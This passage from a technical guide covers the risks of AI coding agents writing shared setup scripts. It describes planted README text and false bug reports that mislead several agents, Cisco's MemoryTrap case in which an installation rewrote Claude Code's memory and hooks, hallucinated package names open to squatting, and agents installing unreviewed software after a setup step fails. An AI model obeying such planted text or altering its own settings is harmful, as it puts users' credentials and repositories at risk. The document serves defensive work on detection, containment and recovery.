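Both runs should start from the same base image at about the same time, or new package versions will cause spurious differences. A program outside the containers should record the runs, since a harmful command could alter records kept inside them.

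### A comparison that exposes an extra download

Consider the small Python web application again. One agent's contract installs the Python packages with a single command that reads the project's lockfile. The other agent's contract installs them one at a time, giving each exact version. Both contracts pass a clean replay. The results of the comparison, with invented numbers, look like this:

| | Contract 1 | Contract 2 |
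|---|---|---|
| System packages | 6 | The same 6 |
| Python packages | 42 | The same 42, with the same hashes |
| Addresses contacted | Ubuntu's package archive and PyPI | Ubuntu's package archive, PyPI and one other site |
| Files changed outside the project | Package folders and caches | Package folders and caches, and one new program in the user's home folder |
| Tests | 118 passed | 118 passed |

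If N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> are the sets of addresses that the two contracts contacted, the reviewer needs to look only at the addresses that appear in one set and not the other:

N<sub>1</sub> △ N<sub>2</sub> = {the other site}

Setting aside the many differences in wording between the contracts leaves one download and one new file to explain. Neither showed up in the tests.

The comparison doesn't show which contract is wrong. The extra program might be malicious, or it might be a formatting tool that all the project's developers use and the first agent overlooked. The reviewer can find out by tracing the command to its source and replaying the contract without it, as with any other unexplained command.

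Real comparisons will also turn up harmless differences. Python, for example, stores compiled copies of its files that may contain dates, so a team has to decide in advance which differences to ignore. An attacker could hide a change in anything the team ignores.

### When both agents read the same false statement

In the notation used earlier for contracts written from scratch, the two contracts are

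C<sub>1</sub> = W(R, A<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>) and C<sub>2</sub> = W(R, A<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>)

where W is the writing process, R the repository, A what each agent brings to the job, and x chance. Only A and x differ, so the comparison can expose a fault that comes from one agent or from bad luck. This includes an unsafe habit that one agent has picked up and would put into every contract it writes, which is the closest thing to a poisoned compiler. But R is the same on both sides. If the README tells developers to install a harmful package, both agents may do so, and the package cancels out just as the altered strip did.

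Wheeler's test has the same limit, because malicious code in a compiler's source would appear in both of the binaries being compared. But he expects someone to review the source, which developers are used to doing. A repository's instructions are scattered across files, web pages and bug reports, and an agent usually writes the contract because nobody wanted to read them all.

The comparison also misses problems in other inputs that both runs share. A poisoned base image would affect both containers, and if a worm has infected a package on PyPI, both contracts will download the same infected file with the same hash.

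Using models from different companies offers limited protection, because text that misleads one agent often misleads others. Tenet's false error reports and the AI Now Institute's planted text each misled more than one agent. The table shows how often a comparison would help if the same text misled each agent independently, with the probability in the left column.

| Chance of misleading each agent | Neither is misled | Only one is misled, and the contracts differ | Both are misled, and the contracts match |
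|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 79% | 4% | 33% | 62% |

The last row uses the attack success rate from IssueTrojanBench. Against an attack that effective, the comparison would miss nearly twice as many cases as it caught. It works much better against text that rarely fools an agent, but only if the agents fail independently. If the same 10% of cases fool both agents, the comparison catches none of them.

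### How often different models make the same mistake

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 and found that independently written versions failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance, probably because some parts of a task are difficult for everyone.

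Wheeler argues that this result doesn't undermine his test, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. Setup contracts don't have that protection, because two agents can easily skip the same awkward dependency or trust the same outdated page.

Language models tend to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. So replacing both agents with better ones would reduce the number of mistakes, but the comparison might miss a larger share of the remaining ones. The study used test questions with fixed answers, so the rate of shared errors in setup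 commands could be higher or lower.

The evidence on invented package names is more encouraging. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register those names, like the unclaimed ones in llms.txt files. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. Most of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models, so comparing the output with a second model's would usually have exposed them.

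Asking the same model again would have been much less useful. When the researchers repeated prompts that had led to invented package names, 43% of those names came back in all ten repetitions. The study's models are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer packages. An agent that runs its commands will also notice if a package doesn't exist, but it won't notice the mistake if an attacker has already registered the name.

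### Giving the two agents different evidence

Since shared evidence is the main weakness, the team could give each agent different evidence. One might work from the README and documentation, and the other from the CI configuration, package lists and lockfiles. A harmful package that only the README mentions would then appear in only one contract. The second agent could also work from a version of the repository from before a recent change to the setup instructions, although legitimate changes to the project's dependencies would then show up as differences too.

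Each agent would have less information, so more of the contracts would probably fail. An attacker who can edit the whole repository could also plant the same package in all of these files. But an outsider who can only submit bug reports, or who controls one web page, would find it much harder to influence both agents.

Generating a second contract also roughly doubles the work of writing. At the median times Fu and colleagues measured, a team would need to reuse the contract about thirty times, instead of fifteen, to recover the agents' working time, not counting the time a person spends on the differences. That extra time is small if 200 agents will use the contract, but if only three developers share it, reading the commands carefully is probably a better use of the time.

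## Limiting the damage and withdrawing a bad contract

If two agents read the same false README, both may write a bad contract, and a reviewer may approve it. A team should therefore run even an approved contract as if it might be harmful. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives similar advice about AI agents in general. It tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Four limits matter most during setup.

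| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials in the container | A setup command stealing passwords or keys | Private packages need another route |
| Network access only to named package sources | Downloads from unknown servers, and leaks to them | Setups fail until the list is complete |
| No write access to the contract or the agent's settings | A harmful change that later agents inherit | Agents can't fix an outdated command themselves |
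| A person approves each change to the contract | An unread version reaching other agents | Repairs wait for a reviewer |

There appear to be no published figures on how often these limits stop a harmful setup or break a sound one.

### Keeping credentials out of the container

A setup command can read any password or key stored in the container, so the safest container has none. This is easy if all the project's dependencies are public, but a project with private packages needs some way to log in.

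OpenAI recommends a credential broker, a service outside the container that adds the key to approved requests after they leave the container. Commands in the container can use the key but can't copy it, although a harmful command could still misuse it during the session. Anthropic runs a similar broker for the cloud version of Claude Code, but a session connects to it only after the setup script finishes. The team therefore has to install packages that need the broker in a later step. That step runs in every session because the saved disk doesn't include its results.

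If the container must hold a key, the key should expire soon and permit very little. Ellipsis gives each container a GitHub token that lasts one hour. By default the token has every permission the customer has granted Ellipsis, but the customer can make it read-only. GitHub then rejects any attempt to use it to change the repository.

### Limiting the network during setup

The table compares how three products treat the setup phase, which often has more access than the agent gets afterwards.

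| Product | Network access during setup | Stored secrets during setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in the cloud | The sites that the environment allows | Withheld |
| Codex in the cloud | The whole internet | Available, then removed |
| Copilot | No limit from GitHub's firewall | Available |

GitHub warns that its firewall doesn't apply to programs started by setup steps, and those steps can also use the secrets GitHub stores for the agent. With Codex or Copilot, a team that wants to limit network access during setup has to do it elsewhere, for example by running the contract in its own container behind its own firewall.

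OpenAI's and Anthropic's ready-made lists of allowed sites include GitHub, Docker Hub, PyPI and npm, where almost anyone can publish. These lists block downloads from unlisted servers but not an infected package on PyPI. A team can get more protection by allowing only its own package server, stocked with versions it has reviewed, but then someone has to add every new package.

The team can use the reviewer's recorded replay as a first draft of the list. If the small Python web application's setup contacted only Ubuntu's archive and PyPI, the team can allow those two sites and investigate if the setup later tries to reach a third. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, finding the right sites may take "some trial and error". GitHub makes this easier for the agent's own commands by reporting each blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

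OpenAI also lets users restrict the agent to types of web request that normally fetch information, which blocks ordinary uploads, but data can still leak. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any network access can leak data the agent can read. Its *Beyond permission prompts* is less cautious and states that with limits on files and the network, even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". The warning is more accurate for setup, which usually needs some network access to install anything. Credentials should therefore stay out of the container even if the list of allowed sites is short.

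### Protecting the contract and the agent's settings

Setup can also change files that outlast the container. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, describes an example that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code and named MemoryTrap. A developer copied a repository, Claude Code suggested installing its missing packages, and the developer agreed. The installation changed the agent's memory and its global hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. The changes affected later sessions in other projects, even after the computer restarted.

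Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This made the route Cisco found less dangerous, but other saved settings can also influence an agent. The setup container should therefore have no access to the folder where the agent keeps its memory, hooks and settings. This rule blocks some legitimate uses, such as writing a personal CLAUDE.md file with a setup script, which Anthropic's documentation suggests. A team that follows the rule would have to set those preferences another way.

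The contract needs protection too. By default, Anthropic lets sandboxed commands write to the working directory, which normally includes the .bootstrap folder. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes .git, .agents and .codex read-only by default, but not .bootstrap. Claude Code can change a file with its editing tools or through a shell command, and the University of Vermont points out that a rule for one doesn't automatically cover the other. The simplest solution is to supply the contract from outside the container as a read-only folder.

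An agent that can push changes to the shared repository could still alter the original. Anthropic's GitHub proxy doesn't limit which branches (parallel versions of the project) an agent can update, so Anthropic refers users to GitHub's branch protection rules, which a team can use to require a maintainer's approval for changes.

### Approval, and what happens when setup fails

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that the people who design or operate a system, rather than the agent, should decide when it needs human approval. For contracts, a simple rule is that an agent may run an approved version freely but may not change it. Requests for approval will then be rare enough for someone to read each one properly.

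OpenAI offers an automatic reviewer for Codex, but it checks only actions that already need approval. Editing a file in the workspace normally doesn't need approval, so the reviewer would not check a change to a contract stored there.

Stricter limits will make more setups fail, at least at first, and products handle failure differently. OpenAI doesn't start its hosted agents if a setup command fails, and Ellipsis ends the session. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that Copilot starts working anyway, so that a broken setup step doesn't hold up the team. An agent that does this may install the missing software with commands that nobody has reviewed. Stopping is safer for a shared contract and gets someone to look at the failure. To avoid leaving 40 agents idle, the team can let them use the last approved image until the repair is ready.

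Anthropic suggests letting non-critical commands fail without stopping the script. A team that does this should still log the failures, since a blocked download may be the only sign of a harmful command.

### Keeping, repairing or regenerating a contract

| Situation | Best choice |
|---|---|
| The contract works, and a reviewer can explain every command | Keep it until it expires |
| One command has stopped working for a known reason | Repair that command, review the change and run a clean replay |
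| Nobody can explain a command, or many repairs have accumulated | Stop using the contract and regenerate it |
| A command is harmful | Withdraw the contract, find the source of the command, then regenerate |

Repairing a contract is quicker than regenerating it, but repair keeps everything that nobody thought to question. Regeneration usually takes less than half an hour, but it can fail. Fu and colleagues' system produced no working contract for about one project in 14, although a project that already has a working contract is probably easier than average.

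Every contract should have an expiry date, so that a bad one eventually goes out of use even if nobody notices the problem. The best interval depends on how often agents use the contract, because it takes about fifteen uses to save as much time as the contract took to write. If 40 agents each use it once a day, it reaches that point within the first day, and the team could replace it every month with little lost time. A contract that agents use twice a week needs between seven and eight weeks, so replacing it monthly would take more time than it saves. Each replacement also needs a new review. If nobody has time for that, automatic regeneration would replace a reviewed contract with an unreviewed one.

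### What regeneration leaves in place

In the notation used earlier, regenerating a contract from the repository, R, gives

C<sub>new</sub> = W(R, A, x)

Running it produces an environment:

E = Run(C<sub>new</sub>, b, d)

Here b is the base image and d is the software that the contract downloads. Neither formula includes the old contract, so its text can't affect the result, provided the team has first removed all traces of it from the repository.

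However, R and b have not changed. If the old contract installed a harmful package because the README recommended it, the new one will probably do the same unless the team corrects the README first. If the base image contains an altered program, every environment built from it will still contain that program, even if the new contract's text is faultless.

Some teams can't replace the base image. Anthropic doesn't yet support this in its hosted environments, and Ellipsis lets customers add to its base image but not replace it. If a vendor's image were contaminated, those customers would have to wait for the vendor to fix it or move the work to machines they control.

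Saved images are a similar problem, because they can keep what an old contract installed after the team has replaced it.

| Product | How long a saved environment can last | What forces a rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in the cloud | About seven days | Changing the setup script or the allowed sites |
| Codex in the cloud | Up to 12 hours | Changing the setup script |
| Ellipsis | Indefinitely in effect, because each new image can start from the last | Requesting a full rebuild |

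The figure for Codex comes from *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026). Ellipsis saves time by running the setup for a new commit on top of the previous image, so package managers install only what has changed. But a harmful file in one image can then carry over to the next, even if the current setup script would not create it. This is like the successor edge in the NixOS experiment, except that the file doesn't have to do anything to survive. A full rebuild prevents this carryover because it ignores the saved images.

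### Withdrawing a contract that 40 agents have used

The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the Australian government, calls for AI systems to have kill switches, rollback and a way to restore the last known safe state. Doing this for a contract takes several steps, and their order matters.

Suppose a maintainer approves a contract on 1 June, and on 10 June someone discovers that one of its commands sends data to an unknown server. By then 40 agents have run it. Nine are still working, and six have edited instruction files that other agents use.

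1. **Stop distribution.** The team removes the contract's hash from the approved list, so that the program that loads contracts rejects every copy. It then deals with the nine running agents. In Claude Code's cloud, archiving an environment prevents new sessions but doesn't end the current ones, which also keep any network secrets, so the team should delete those secrets first. Tightening the network settings takes effect in running sessions within about a minute, but doesn't cover some traffic, including GitHub's. The team saves the logs and any files it needs as evidence, then ends the sessions.
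2. **Find the agents and images.** A search of the session records for the hash turns up the 40 agents and one saved image. Two later images started from that one, so three are suspect. The team also searches other contracts for the harmful command, because a contract that someone copied and edited will have a different hash.
3. **Replace exposed credentials.** All 40 setups had the same 90-day token for a private package server, and each had its own one-hour GitHub token. The team cancels the long-lived token and checks the server's log for unexplained use. The GitHub tokens of finished sessions have expired, but a thief could have used them within the hour, so the team checks GitHub's records too. New credentials go only to rebuilt machines, since the old ones might leak them again.
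4. **Rebuild from an earlier trusted image.** The team deletes the three suspect images and starts from one made before 1 June, then installs the security updates it has missed. Reopening a paused session isn't enough, because Anthropic normally restores the same machine with its files.
5. **Check what the agents wrote afterwards.** This covers code, instruction files, memory, skills and other contracts.

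The six agents that edited instruction files come first in the last step because their edits could have affected agents that never ran the contract. Suppose they changed four AGENTS.md files, and 25 other agents then loaded those files. Two of the 25 added skills to a shared library, and five more agents loaded the skills. If E<sub>0</sub> is the set of agents that ran the contract, the team can find the rest with

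E<sub>k+1</sub> = E<sub>k</sub> ∪ {agents that loaded a shared file after an agent in E<sub>k</sub> changed it}

counting only changes made after the agent itself was exposed. The list grows from 40 agents to 65 and then to 70. It stops there because the last five changed nothing that other agents use.

An agent on the list may have done nothing wrong. If a person reads the edits to the four AGENTS.md files and finds them all harmless, the team can remove the 30 agents added later, so reading those files is the best use of the team's first hour. If an edit is harmful or unclear, the team should restore the version from before the edit and add back any useful lines by hand.

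The other 34 agents may have changed ordinary code. The team can close their unmerged pull requests and have someone review the changes the project has already accepted. Passing tests would not show that the accepted changes are safe, since Roesner and Kohno's agents kept an unsafe habit through further rounds of clean tests.

### The records a withdrawal needs

The team could do all this only because it had kept the right records before anything went wrong.

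| Record | What it lets the team find |
|---|---|
| The contract's hash, with the ID and time of each session that ran it | The 40 agents |
| Each image's hash, and the hash of the image it started from | The three suspect images |
| The credentials available to each setup, and logs of their use | The tokens to replace, and any misuse |
| The files that each session changed and loaded | The six editors, and the 30 agents they may have affected |
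| Earlier images, instruction files and memory | A safe state to restore |

Existing products provide some of this. Ellipsis keeps the full setup log after the container is gone. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent's commits link to the session that produced them, unless someone turns this off. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool that saves snapshots of an agent's memory, records where entries came from and can restore an earlier state.

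Records of what agents read are the most likely to be missing. Version control shows who changed AGENTS.md, but not which sessions loaded it. Without those records, the team can assume that every session started in the project after the change loaded the file. This may count some agents that never loaded it, but it is unlikely to miss many that did.

Agents should not be able to edit these records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

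The team also has to keep records for at least as long as a contract can stay in use. If contracts expire after 30 days but session logs last only 14, a team that discovers a bad contract on its last day can't identify the agents that used it in the first 16. An organisation with 200 agents and no logs would have to treat all 200 as exposed, even if only 40 had run the contract.
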